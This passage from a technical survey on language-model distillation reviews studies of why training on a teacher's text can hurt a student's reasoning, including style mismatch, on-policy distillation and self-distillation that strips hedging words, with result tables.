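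Most students kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. Math scores fell sharply for some pairs of models and hardly changed for others. The damage seems to affect long reasoning in particular, since competition problems usually need a long chain of reasoning while an MMLU answer is a single token, and students also lost more on the harder levels of MATH-500. With 200 problems, a score near 50% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

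Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, and poor answers to those might have taught the students bad habits. The researchers removed the problems and trained the students again, but this made no difference.

### Four explanations for the loss

A weak teacher probably makes the damage worse, but it isn't the main cause. The researchers first considered whether a student might pick up its teacher's level of ability from chat answers and then perform at that level in mathematics too. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The researchers also fitted a line relating each student's drop in performance to the gap in performance between it and its teacher. The line predicted a substantial drop even when the two were equally good. The correlation depended mostly on the Llama teachers, which are bad at mathematics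 and tend to damage their students. Without them, it fell to 0.389.

The decline in mathematics correlated only weakly with the perplexity of the teacher's text, which measures how surprising the text is to the student. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the student is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Surprising text was another possible cause of the decline because fitting it might push the parameters a long way in haphazard directions. However, lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-3.1-8B had a higher perplexity than the chat answers, and training students on them did much less damage.

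The researchers also tested whether training had acted like random noise in the parameters, which should make a model worse in every context. They trained students on an even mixture of the students' own answers, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". They then gave the students mathematics problems with one of the two labels in the system prompt. The students did worse than before training when the label was mode B, but as well as before when it was mode A. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the training had not destroyed the ability.

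The researchers' explanation is that the teacher's text forces a student to reason in an unfamiliar style. Reinforcement learning taught each model to solve problems in its own way, and a model may be worse at solving them in another model's way. For example, Qwen models usually write mathematics in LaTeX and markdown, which they often use even in chat. They stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

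This would explain why the number lists did little harm, since they contain no reasoning to imitate. The researchers also used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. They trained the models on a teacher's answers with the trace switched off, then switched it on for the mathematics tests. The models kept their mathematical ability, as one would expect if the damage comes from changing how a model writes its reasoning.

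In another test, the researchers put ten of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and left them out afterwards. The examples already show the teacher's voice, so training is less likely to make that voice the student's default. This reduced the damage in Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B less. Using a Qwen model's answers in the prompt instead never helped, so a long prompt alone was not enough.

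The researchers consider each of these results weak by itself and find them convincing together.

But their broad definition of style includes a model's method, so a damaged student may have adopted a worse method as well as a different voice. The two-mode experiment can't distinguish these changes, because a student could switch either on and off with a label.

### Getting the scores back

The recovery tests suggest that most of the ability survived. After brief retraining on their own earlier chat answers, most students of Llama-3.1-8B returned to their original mathematics scores. Starting a solution with some of the original student's words also helped.

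Other methods worked less well. Repeated sampling only narrowed the gap between the damaged and the original Qwen3-30B. Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems restored only some students, though the researchers suspect that better settings would have recovered more.

LoRA can change a model in only a few directions, so it might have made the damage look shallower than it usually is. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests with full-parameter training. The Qwen students again did well in mode A and recovered fully after training on their own answers. Llama-3.3-70B got worse in both modes and recovered only partly. The researchers suggest that Llama may have trouble telling the 8B model's answers from its own, but they don't know why that would matter only in full-parameter training. Llama may also have really lost some ability.

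For preference tuning, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write both answers in each pair, one in pirate talk and one in ordinary English, and trained Qwen3-30B with DPO to prefer the pirate answer. Its mathematics did not get worse, probably because both answers shared Llama's style and the effect of that style cancelled out. But it did not learn to talk like a pirate either. With a smaller $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model, it sometimes talked like a pirate, but it also filled some answers with brackets and asterisks.

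### How far the model moves

The size of such losses also depends on how the model is trained. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that when a model is trained on a specialised subject, a smaller learning rate (the size of each parameter update) greatly reduces the loss of general capabilities but does not always eliminate it. The gains in that subject are similar.

Stopping training early can also give a misleading result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, students trained on long reasoning traces first got worse at subjects they weren't trained on, then recovered and improved as training continued. We have less reason to expect the same recovery from more training on chat answers, because those students were learning from worked reasoning.

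Shenfeld (2026), in *RL's Razor*, proposes a more general rule that the amount a model forgets depends on the KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to find a solution close to the original model, while SFT can end up arbitrarily far from it.

This is compatible with the weak correlation between perplexity and damage, because perplexity measures how strange the text was to the student before training, while the KL divergence measures how much the student has changed since. A student may change little even when trained on very strange text if training is short or the learning rate is low.

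### Mixing the teacher's solutions with the student's style

If unfamiliar phrasing causes the damage, a developer could keep the teacher's solutions and change the phrasing. Huang and colleagues built a system called TESSY to do this. Their student was Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to write reasoning traces, and their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, a better programmer. For a fixed training text, their division of the loss comes to

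$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t\in C}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\sum_{t\in S}\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $C$ is the set of positions with capability tokens, such as code and numbers, and $S$ is the set with style tokens. Only the first sum needs to fall for the student to program better. Huang and colleagues argue that the second sum does little harm in a base model, which picks up a style easily. A reasoning model already has a firm style, and changing it can interfere with learning the rest.

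TESSY leaves the loss unchanged and changes which model writes each part of the training text. The student first writes up to 20 tokens, typically starting with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see". A small classifier finds the first capability token and deletes it and everything after it. The teacher then continues for up to 20 tokens, and a second classifier cuts its text at the first style token. The two models alternate until the reasoning is finished, and the student writes the final answer. The teacher writes about 78% of the tokens.

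In one example, the task is to find the fewest steps needed to delete a string when each step can remove any palindrome. In the combined text, the student writes "Alternatively, here's an idea", and the teacher supplies the idea of pairing a character with a matching one later in the string.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for up to nine passes on 80,000 programming examples written in various ways. The first three columns give scores on programming tests, and the other two show whether the training affected mathematics and science.

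| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.09 | 25.35 | 18.75 | 69.17 | 60.16 |
| Student, best of five attempts | 54.55 | 26.06 | 18.32 | 66.77 | 60.61 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.33 | 21.39 | 14.01 | 64.48 | 60.42 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.90 | 24.36 | 12.50 | 69.06 | 54.29 |
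| Teacher alone | 41.32 | 22.10 | 8.73 | 66.46 | 55.81 |
| Both, alternating (TESSY) | 62.87 | 36.69 | 25.43 | 70.10 | 59.34 |

Training on the teacher's own programming solutions made the student worse at programming. Training on the alternating text made it much better, even though the teacher had written most of that text. So the student could learn from this teacher, but something about the teacher's unmixed text interfered with learning.

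Style may not be the only obstacle. On LiveCodeBench-V5, the student did worst after training on its own reasoning followed by the teacher's final answer. The student had written all of the reasoning, so the reasoning's style can't explain that result. The teacher's answer may not have fit the reasoning before it.

Length is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues compared the solutions themselves on OJBench. When both were limited to 40,000 tokens, TESSY's solutions scored 11 points higher than those of the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, but the teacher moved slightly ahead when it could write 64,000. The tests of the trained students also limited reasoning to 40,000 tokens, so a student that had learned to write at the teacher's length might often have reached the limit before finishing.

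The benefit of mixing also varied with the models. A larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained slightly from GPT-OSS-120B's unmixed solutions and considerably more from TESSY. TESSY beat the teacher's text by only about one point when the teacher was Qwen3-235B, which is from the student's family, compared with about 17 points when the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B. Text made with one Qwen student worked slightly less well for training the other.

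Training on the teacher's unmixed solutions improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, though it had harmed the finished reasoning model. This helps explain why R1's traces worked so well for DeepSeek's students, which did not yet have a long-reasoning style to lose. Starting again from a base model is still a poor way to avoid the problem, because the tuned base models scored about 11 points below the untuned reasoning model.

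*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared two styles of reasoning more directly. Both training sets had the same 5,000 questions and the same answers by Anthropic's Fable 5. One contained Fable 5's own reasoning, and the other contained reasoning that a Qwen model had written to fit those answers. The student, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, scored 64.6% on the programming test HumanEval+ after training on Fable 5's reasoning and 68.3% after training on the Qwen model's. On MBPP+, another programming test, it scored 52.4% and 59.5%, respectively.

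Each set had only one training run, and the HumanEval+ difference is small compared with the swings during training. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and then climbed back. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at all five checkpoints.

A familiar style was not enough, however. Wang also trained the student on reasoning and answers by Qwen3.8-Max, whose traces had taught the rewriting model its style. That student scored only 47.0% and 24.6% and often repeated itself in loops.

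### Small students and long traces

A student's size also affects what it can learn from a teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison was between long traces by QwQ-32B-Preview and short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other was between solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and solutions by the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table gives the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

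| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Short solutions worked better for students with up to 3 billion parameters, and long traces worked better for larger ones. The Llama students showed the same pattern. The effect of the teacher's size was less consistent, and some of the differences are too small to interpret. A single problem on AIME 2024, one of the five tests, changes the five-test average by 0.67 points.

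Long traces and large teachers mostly changed how likely the students were to use words such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Like the students trained on shuffled traces, a small student can apparently learn to sound like a careful reasoner without gaining much from it. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge they need, because a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces.

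The 3B student averaged 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues tried several proportions and this one scored highest, so the figure may be slightly high.

The paper's title is too broad, because DeepSeek's 1.5B student learned a great deal from long traces. That student was trained on about 800,000 examples, more than 100 times as many as the students in this paper, so the paper's results are better evidence about small students with small training sets.

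*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check before training whether a student can use a particular solution. The researchers show the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and see whether it can finish it. Over 1,000 solutions, a 0.6B student succeeded 71.0% of the time, a 1.7B student 85.5% and a 4B student 91.9%. Larger students also solve more problems without help, so part of this rise reflects their ability rather than how well the solutions suit them.

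Training students to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens raised the 0.6B student's olympiad score by 4.3 points and the 1.7B student's by 2.6, but the 4B student's did not change and the 8B student's fell by 1.0. The extra information in the teacher's probabilities seems to help most when a student can't yet follow many of the solutions.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

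Larger students can also learn less from a stronger teacher. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to answer questions about long documents. They used about 10,000 questions and had different teachers write the answers. They tested the student on CL-bench, which counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. Before this training, the student scored 13.7%.

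| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning (median tokens) | Student's reasoning (median tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, but its student did no better than the student of GLM-5.2, the weakest. Each student reasoned at about the same length as its teacher. Wu and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K3 can solve these tasks with little reasoning, and that its student learned to reason briefly without gaining the skill to solve them that way.

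In one task, the model plays Mervin, a grumpy neighbour who is helping to install a doorbell. He is instructed to gruffly turn away personal questions. The user has lost a screw and asks whether Mervin has one at home. Both teachers passed this task. The student trained on Kimi-K3's answers reasoned for 155 tokens, didn't recognise the question as personal and broke the rule. The student trained on Qwen3.8-2.4T's answers reasoned for 408 tokens, checked the rules one at a time and followed them.

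With only three teachers, it is hard to know whether length made the difference. Qwen3.8-2.4T is also from the student's model family, so its style may have been easier to learn. The teacher affected other abilities too. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the student of Qwen3.8-2.4T rose from 57.7% to 71.7%, while the student of GLM-5.2 fell to 55.7%.

Some of these differences disappeared after reinforcement learning on the same questions. The students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T then scored 24.5% and 24.6% on CL-bench, though the Qwen student was still ahead on a related test of everyday documents, by 13.8% to 9.1%. The choice of teacher may therefore matter less to a developer who plans a long stage of reinforcement learning, at least for the task that stage covers.

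### On-policy distillation

In all of these experiments, the student learned from a fixed text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so training takes place on the kind of text the student will actually produce. The usual loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

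where $P_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over answers $y$ that the student writes. Many developers save computation by looking only at the token the student wrote at each position. Its score is

$$A_t=\log P_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave the token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, training makes it more likely.

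Huan and colleagues give one reason to prefer this to ordinary SFT on a teacher's text. They conclude that training a model on its own text is what allows gains in mathematics to carry over to other subjects, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised learning. SFT on another model's text also changed the student's internal representations much more than training on its own text did.

On-policy distillation can fail even with a strong teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, propose that it succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher offers something the student has not already encountered in training.

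To test the first condition, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two teachers that had broadly similar scores. One was Qwen3-4B, a finished chat model. The other was the 4B base model after reinforcement learning, so it was closer to the student in style. The student learned more from the second teacher. At the start of training, that teacher's most probable tokens also overlapped more with the student's.

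The test of the second condition used two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the 1.5B as the student and the 7B as the teacher. Both had learned from the same data, and the 1.5B model improved little. After further training with reinforcement learning, the 7B model was a much better teacher.

One test trained JustRL-1.5B, a version of DeepSeek's 1.5B model that reinforcement learning had improved, with the model's earlier, weaker version as the teacher. JustRL-1.5B lost almost exactly what it had gained. The same happened with the 7B model as the teacher, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. A student can therefore get worse by imitating a teacher that scores higher.

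### Why a student may not learn the teacher's tokens

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain part of this with the mathematics of a single update. If the student gives the token it wrote a probability $p$, a small update changes that probability by an amount between

$$\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\eta\,|A|\,p(1-p)^2$$

where $A$ is the token's score and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 90%. If the student gives it 30%, one update changes its probability at least ten times as much as if the student gives it 0.1%. The student also writes the token 300 times as often, so it gets many more such updates. A token that the student almost never writes is therefore very hard to learn, even when the teacher strongly favours it. Ordinary SFT doesn't have this problem, because it trains on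 the teacher's token whether or not the student would have written it.

Zhang and colleagues measured what they call coverage, which is how much probability a student gives to the tokens that together make up 90% of the teacher's probability. DeepSeek's 1.5B model had high coverage of JustRL-1.5B's tokens and learned well from it. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had much lower coverage of the same teacher's tokens, and it moved further from the teacher at some of the positions where the two disagreed most.

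They also trained DeepSeek's 1.5B model with the 7B teacher that had failed in the earlier study. The student's coverage of that teacher's tokens was lower, and it improved little. This weakens the case for the second condition, because the 7B model may have had plenty of knowledge that the student lacked, but in a form that this kind of training could not pass on.

Positions also interfere with one another because every update changes parameters they all share. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one position at a time, the probability of the token there nearly always moved in the direction of its score. In full batches, it did so only about half the time. In one batch of 200 positions, the end-of-text token accounted for 32% of all the influence on other positions. The teacher assigned it a probability about six billion times lower than the student did at that point.

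Running SFT on the teacher's text first can reduce the mismatch. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. This student did better throughout than one that skipped SFT, though it also saw far more training text. Zhang and colleagues changed the loss instead. Where coverage was low, they weighted it by the teacher's probabilities rather than the student's, so tokens the teacher favoured counted even if the student rarely wrote them. This raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and about 3 points in programming.

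It also helps if the teacher and student share a base model. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026), such pairs stayed closely matched throughout training, while models from different families started with a gap. This may be one reason developers in 2026 usually distilled from teachers built on the student's base model.

Researchers disagree about how to recognise a good teacher in advance. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that the best teacher is neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate. It proposes checking whether the teacher's scores separate the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. But Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the scores of a teacher that failed and one that succeeded did this about equally well. Scores that separate correct answers from wrong ones can apparently still give the student little help in changing individual tokens.

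### When the student's own text misleads the teacher

The teacher scores the student's text, and its scores become less useful as that text becomes less like what the teacher would write. Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over from the student partway through long solutions. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens and became unstable at limits of 10,000 or more.

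Repetition is an extreme case. If a student has written the same sentence many times, the teacher may also predict it next. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes how the two models can then agree almost perfectly on a useless answer. Zhang and colleagues saw a student's agreement with its teacher stay high during training while its answers grew longer and more repetitive. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the student is learning to solve problems.

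The student's mistakes may cause a similar problem. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems that it got right at most 75% of the time, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Accuracy fell in all eight variants of the training they tried, even as the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. They suggest that once the student has made a mistake, the teacher's scores show how to continue from it, not how to avoid it.

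They calculate a 0.8% chance that all eight changes would go in the same direction, up or down, if the training had no effect. This overstates the evidence, because the variants shared a student and many shared a test of only 30 problems. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three runs, so one unusually high baseline score could make several variants look harmful. Three runs of the same variant changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points.

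In an experiment on school word problems, the same training code raised a 0.5B student's score from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 test questions, a far more reliable result. This rules out a general fault in the code, but it can't show that the student's mistakes caused the earlier decline, because the experiment used different models and easier problems.

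## Training on solutions written with the answer in view: the loss of hedging words

A model can get worse at mathematics by training on its own correct solutions, if it had the answer in its prompt when it wrote them. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, attribute this to the loss of hedging words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". These words are among the style tokens that shift most when a model trains on reasoning traces, but Kim and colleagues argue that they also help the model reason. The teacher and student are the same model here, so the decline cannot come from another model's unfamiliar reasoning style.

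### What the model writes when it can see the solution

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, usually a worked solution. The student attempts a problem $x$ without that information. The teacher then reads the attempt $y$ together with the extra information $c$ and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SD}}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)$$

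where $\bar\theta$ are the teacher's parameters, which the update leaves alone. This is the loss of on-policy distillation with $c$ added to the teacher's prompt. It is attractive because developers don't need a stronger model, and many problems already come with solutions. A simpler version is SFT on correct solutions that the model wrote with $c$ in view.

Kim and colleagues first measured how $c$ changes the writing. They chose 100 problems that DeepSeek's 7B student of R1 solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had the model answer each one with different kinds of help. They counted ten hedging words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

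| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Hedging words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

When the model was given the full solution, it wrote about a seventh as much and used about a twentieth as many hedging words. Hedging words fell from 14 to 4.7 per 1,000 tokens, so the shorter length explains only part of the drop. Giving the model a solution without its trace greatly raised accuracy but hardly shortened the answers, apparently because the model still had to find many of the steps.

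Hedging words tend to appear where the next token is uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty and is zero when one token is certain. In answers written without the solution in the prompt, entropy averaged 0.385 over all tokens and 1.34 at hedging words. With natural logarithms, 1.34 corresponds to a choice among nearly four equally likely tokens. Adding the solution to the prompt lowered the overall average to 0.218. The solution narrows the choice of next token, so the model has fewer occasions to write "maybe".

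### How correct solutions can do harm

In their central experiment, Kim and colleagues had the 7B model write two sets of 800 correct answers. It wrote one set unaided, using about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other with the full solution in view, using about 2,000. They then fine-tuned the same model on each set separately. The table shows accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
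|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Unaided answers | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided answers | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the unaided answers barely changed the model's scores. Training on the solution-guided answers lowered its score by nearly two thirds on AIME 2024 and by more than a quarter on the much easier MATH-500, although every answer in the training set was right.

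The explanation resembles Gao's argument about demonstrators who know more than the model. The guided answers are sampled from $P(y\mid x,c)$, with both the problem $x$ and the solution $c$ in view, but the student learns to produce them from $x$ alone. A step that is obvious to someone reading the solution may be a guess to someone who has only the problem. SFT trains the student to take that step without hesitation, but the training text doesn't show how to find it or what to do if it fails.

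One of their problems is to count the ways to place 8 rooks on squares of a single colour on a 9×9 board so that none attack each other. Unaided, the model considered several methods, such as inclusion–exclusion and a recursion, before it identified two separate groups of white squares: those in odd rows and odd columns, and those in even rows and even columns. With the solution in view, it left out this search and went almost straight to the two groups. Both attempts reached the answer 40,320.

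Abandoning failed approaches can more than double a student's success rate. Suppose a problem has three equally plausible approaches and only one works. A writer who can see the solution always picks the right one. A student that copies the writer's confidence picks one approach and sticks to it, so it succeeds a third of the time. If it noticed a failing approach 80% of the time and moved on to another, it would succeed 81% of the time.

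The experiment shows that training on correct text can harm a model, but not that the missing hedging words caused the harm. The two sets also differ sixfold in length and in how many steps they show. The unaided answers are what the model would write anyway, so training on them was likely to change little. Training on a third set, made up of unaided answers cut to 2,000 tokens with their hedging words left in, would help separate these causes.

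### Self-distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues next compared SDPO, a method of on-policy self-distillation, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in attempt $i$ then receives the same score,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

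where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\mathrm{std}(r)$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, tokens in those two score about 1.7 and tokens in the others about −0.6. GRPO therefore makes tokens from right answers more likely, and it has no preference for confident writing unless confident attempts succeed more often.

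Both methods used about 14,000 mathematics problems for training. GRPO raised the 7B model's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023, and the model hedged slightly more. SDPO lowered the model's AIME score by about 40% and its AMC score by about 15% when the teacher saw the full solution, including its trace. The scores fell less when the teacher saw the solution without the trace. SDPO also lowered AIME scores by 12.1% for Qwen3-8B and 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, both with reasoning traces switched on.

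The teacher's predictions differed unusually strongly from the student's at hedging words. The KL divergence between them averaged 0.076 over frequent tokens, but was 1.9 to 6.8 times that average at forms of these words, and highest for "Hmm" at the start of a sentence. GPT-5.4 counted all expressions of uncertainty, including phrases that the word list misses, and found 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

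Some of the hedging was not useful. Qwen3-8B initially hedged even more than the 7B model, and GRPO reduced its hedging while its scores stayed roughly stable. SDPO reduced the hedging further, and accuracy fell.

A problem from AIME 2024 shows how a missing check can lead to a wrong answer. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. After SDPO, the model correctly found that the digits in the top row sum to 8 and that each column's digits sum to 9. It then ignored the first condition, counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. It tested only the example given in the problem, which meets both conditions. Testing another of its supposed solutions, with 999 in the top row and 000 below, would have revealed the mistake, since those columns add up to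 270. After GRPO, the model kept rechecking its conditions and reached the correct answer, 45. This single hand-picked problem illustrates the explanation but adds little evidence for it.

In these runs, the teacher kept the parameters the model had before training. SDPO normally moves the teacher 5% of the way toward the student at each update, so after 14 updates the original model accounts for less than half of it. With this moving teacher, answers shrank faster and accuracy fell further than with the fixed one. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student produces a more confident teacher, which then makes the student even more confident.

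They also tried asking the teacher to reason at length and express as much uncertainty as possible. With the solution still in view, the model's answers grew from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens, and their hedging words increased from 8.8 to 31.4. Both figures were still far below those for answers written without the solution. Self-distillation with this prompt did slightly better but still badly damaged the student. A lower learning rate only delayed the decline.

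### Penalising ten words

To test whether losing the hedging words causes the decline, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO so that it discouraged them. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, that token's score became

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

and all other tokens kept their usual scores. In the example with two right answers out of eight, a "wait" in a right answer would score −0.5 instead of 1.7. The model's answers became shorter and its accuracy fell, which supports a causal role for these words. But accuracy fell less than under self-distillation.

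Kim and colleagues suggest that the list misses many ways of expressing doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure". A model that can no longer write "wait" may still write "let me verify that" and check its work. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. GRPO kept rewarding right answers during the penalty, which may have repaired some of the damage, while SDPO's loss only pulls the model toward the teacher. Self-distillation also changes more than hedging, because it favours whatever a writer who already has the solution would do next, including which approach to take and which steps to skip.

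Li and colleagues' experiments with altered traces support the last explanation, since deleting words such as "wait" and "but" did far less harm than shuffling the steps. If the checks remain in the text, the words that introduce them seem to matter much less.

The penalty could also do harm by discouraging uses of "check", "might" and "likely" that are ordinary in a proof and don't express doubt. Penalising ten equally common words unrelated to uncertainty would show how much of the decline comes from penalising common words in general.

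### Five reasoning models

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, found the same kind of loss more widely. The researchers trained five reasoning models by self-distillation on 15,000 mathematics problems, with a full solution in the teacher's prompt. They averaged accuracy over three competitions, with 16 attempts at each of the 90 problems.

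| Model | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | 1% |

Each of the five models was trained three times, and all 15 runs ended below the starting score. OLMo's decline was small enough to be due to chance.

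Their most useful comparison kept the student and teacher fixed and changed only whether the teacher was given a solution. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from Qwen3-8B without a solution, and fell to 35.0% when the same teacher had one. The rise alone could be noise, but the gap between the two results is unlikely to be. Both runs cut off the student's training attempts at 4,096 tokens, so that limit can't explain the difference.

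Training with the solution-guided teacher barely changed how many problems the student could solve. With 16 attempts per problem, the student solved 61 of the 90 problems at least once, compared with 62 after training with the unaided teacher. However, it became less reliable on the problems it could solve.

The harm also depended on how long the students' answers could be. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the self-distilled models Kaur and colleagues examined did about as well as before or better, because they finished more of their answers within the limit. With limits above 32,000 tokens, they lost this advantage and often did worse than before. A developer who needs to keep answers short might therefore still want this training.

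Kaur and colleagues scored the same student text with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt. In one attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a log-probability 12.7 lower than the student had, making it about 330,000 times less likely. An objection at that point may have been unnecessary given the solution, but the student did not have the solution to rule it out. When the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer, the students' responses stayed closer to their original length and accuracy than when it contained the full solution.

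These results only partly fit Kim and colleagues' account. In the five self-distilled models, hedging words fell from 3.79 to 3.62 per 1,000 tokens, a small drop compared with the loss in accuracy, while words for checking fell from 1.63 to 1.35. Kaur and colleagues propose a broader cause: the solution removes forks, the points where several continuations are plausible. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher's top token had a probability below 25%. In one reasoning model, the median share of positions that were forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher had a full solution. Many forks occur at ordinary words or symbols, so a list of hedging words would miss them. Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that losing forks causes the decline.

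They also trained the 1.7B model on hedging words alone, with a teacher that wasn't given the solution, and accuracy rose slightly to 38.5%. This doesn't test whether suppressing the words is harmful, because that teacher did not suppress them. A more direct test would use a teacher that was given the solution and leave the hedging words out of the loss. Kaur and colleagues report that the developers of OPSD, a similar self-distillation method, now exclude such words from the loss to keep training stable.

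### Whether the solution makes a better teacher

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether showing a teacher the solution improves its guidance, using about 150 points where a student's attempt had gone wrong. The experimenters chose how to continue using either the student's own scores or those of a teacher that had seen the solution, then measured how often the continuations reached the right answer. Using the teacher's scores raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for a 1.7B model, but made no reliable difference for a 4B model (73.7% and 74.3%) or an 8B model (80.5% and 79.3%). Seeing the solution changed the teacher's token scores at every size, but mostly not in a way that helped.

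The content of the solution may also matter less than expected. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with OPSD and varied the solution in the teacher's prompt. When tested with reasoning traces on, the model scored 63.1% before training. It scored 65.0% after training with the right solution, 65.3% with no solution and 65.1% with a solution to a different problem.

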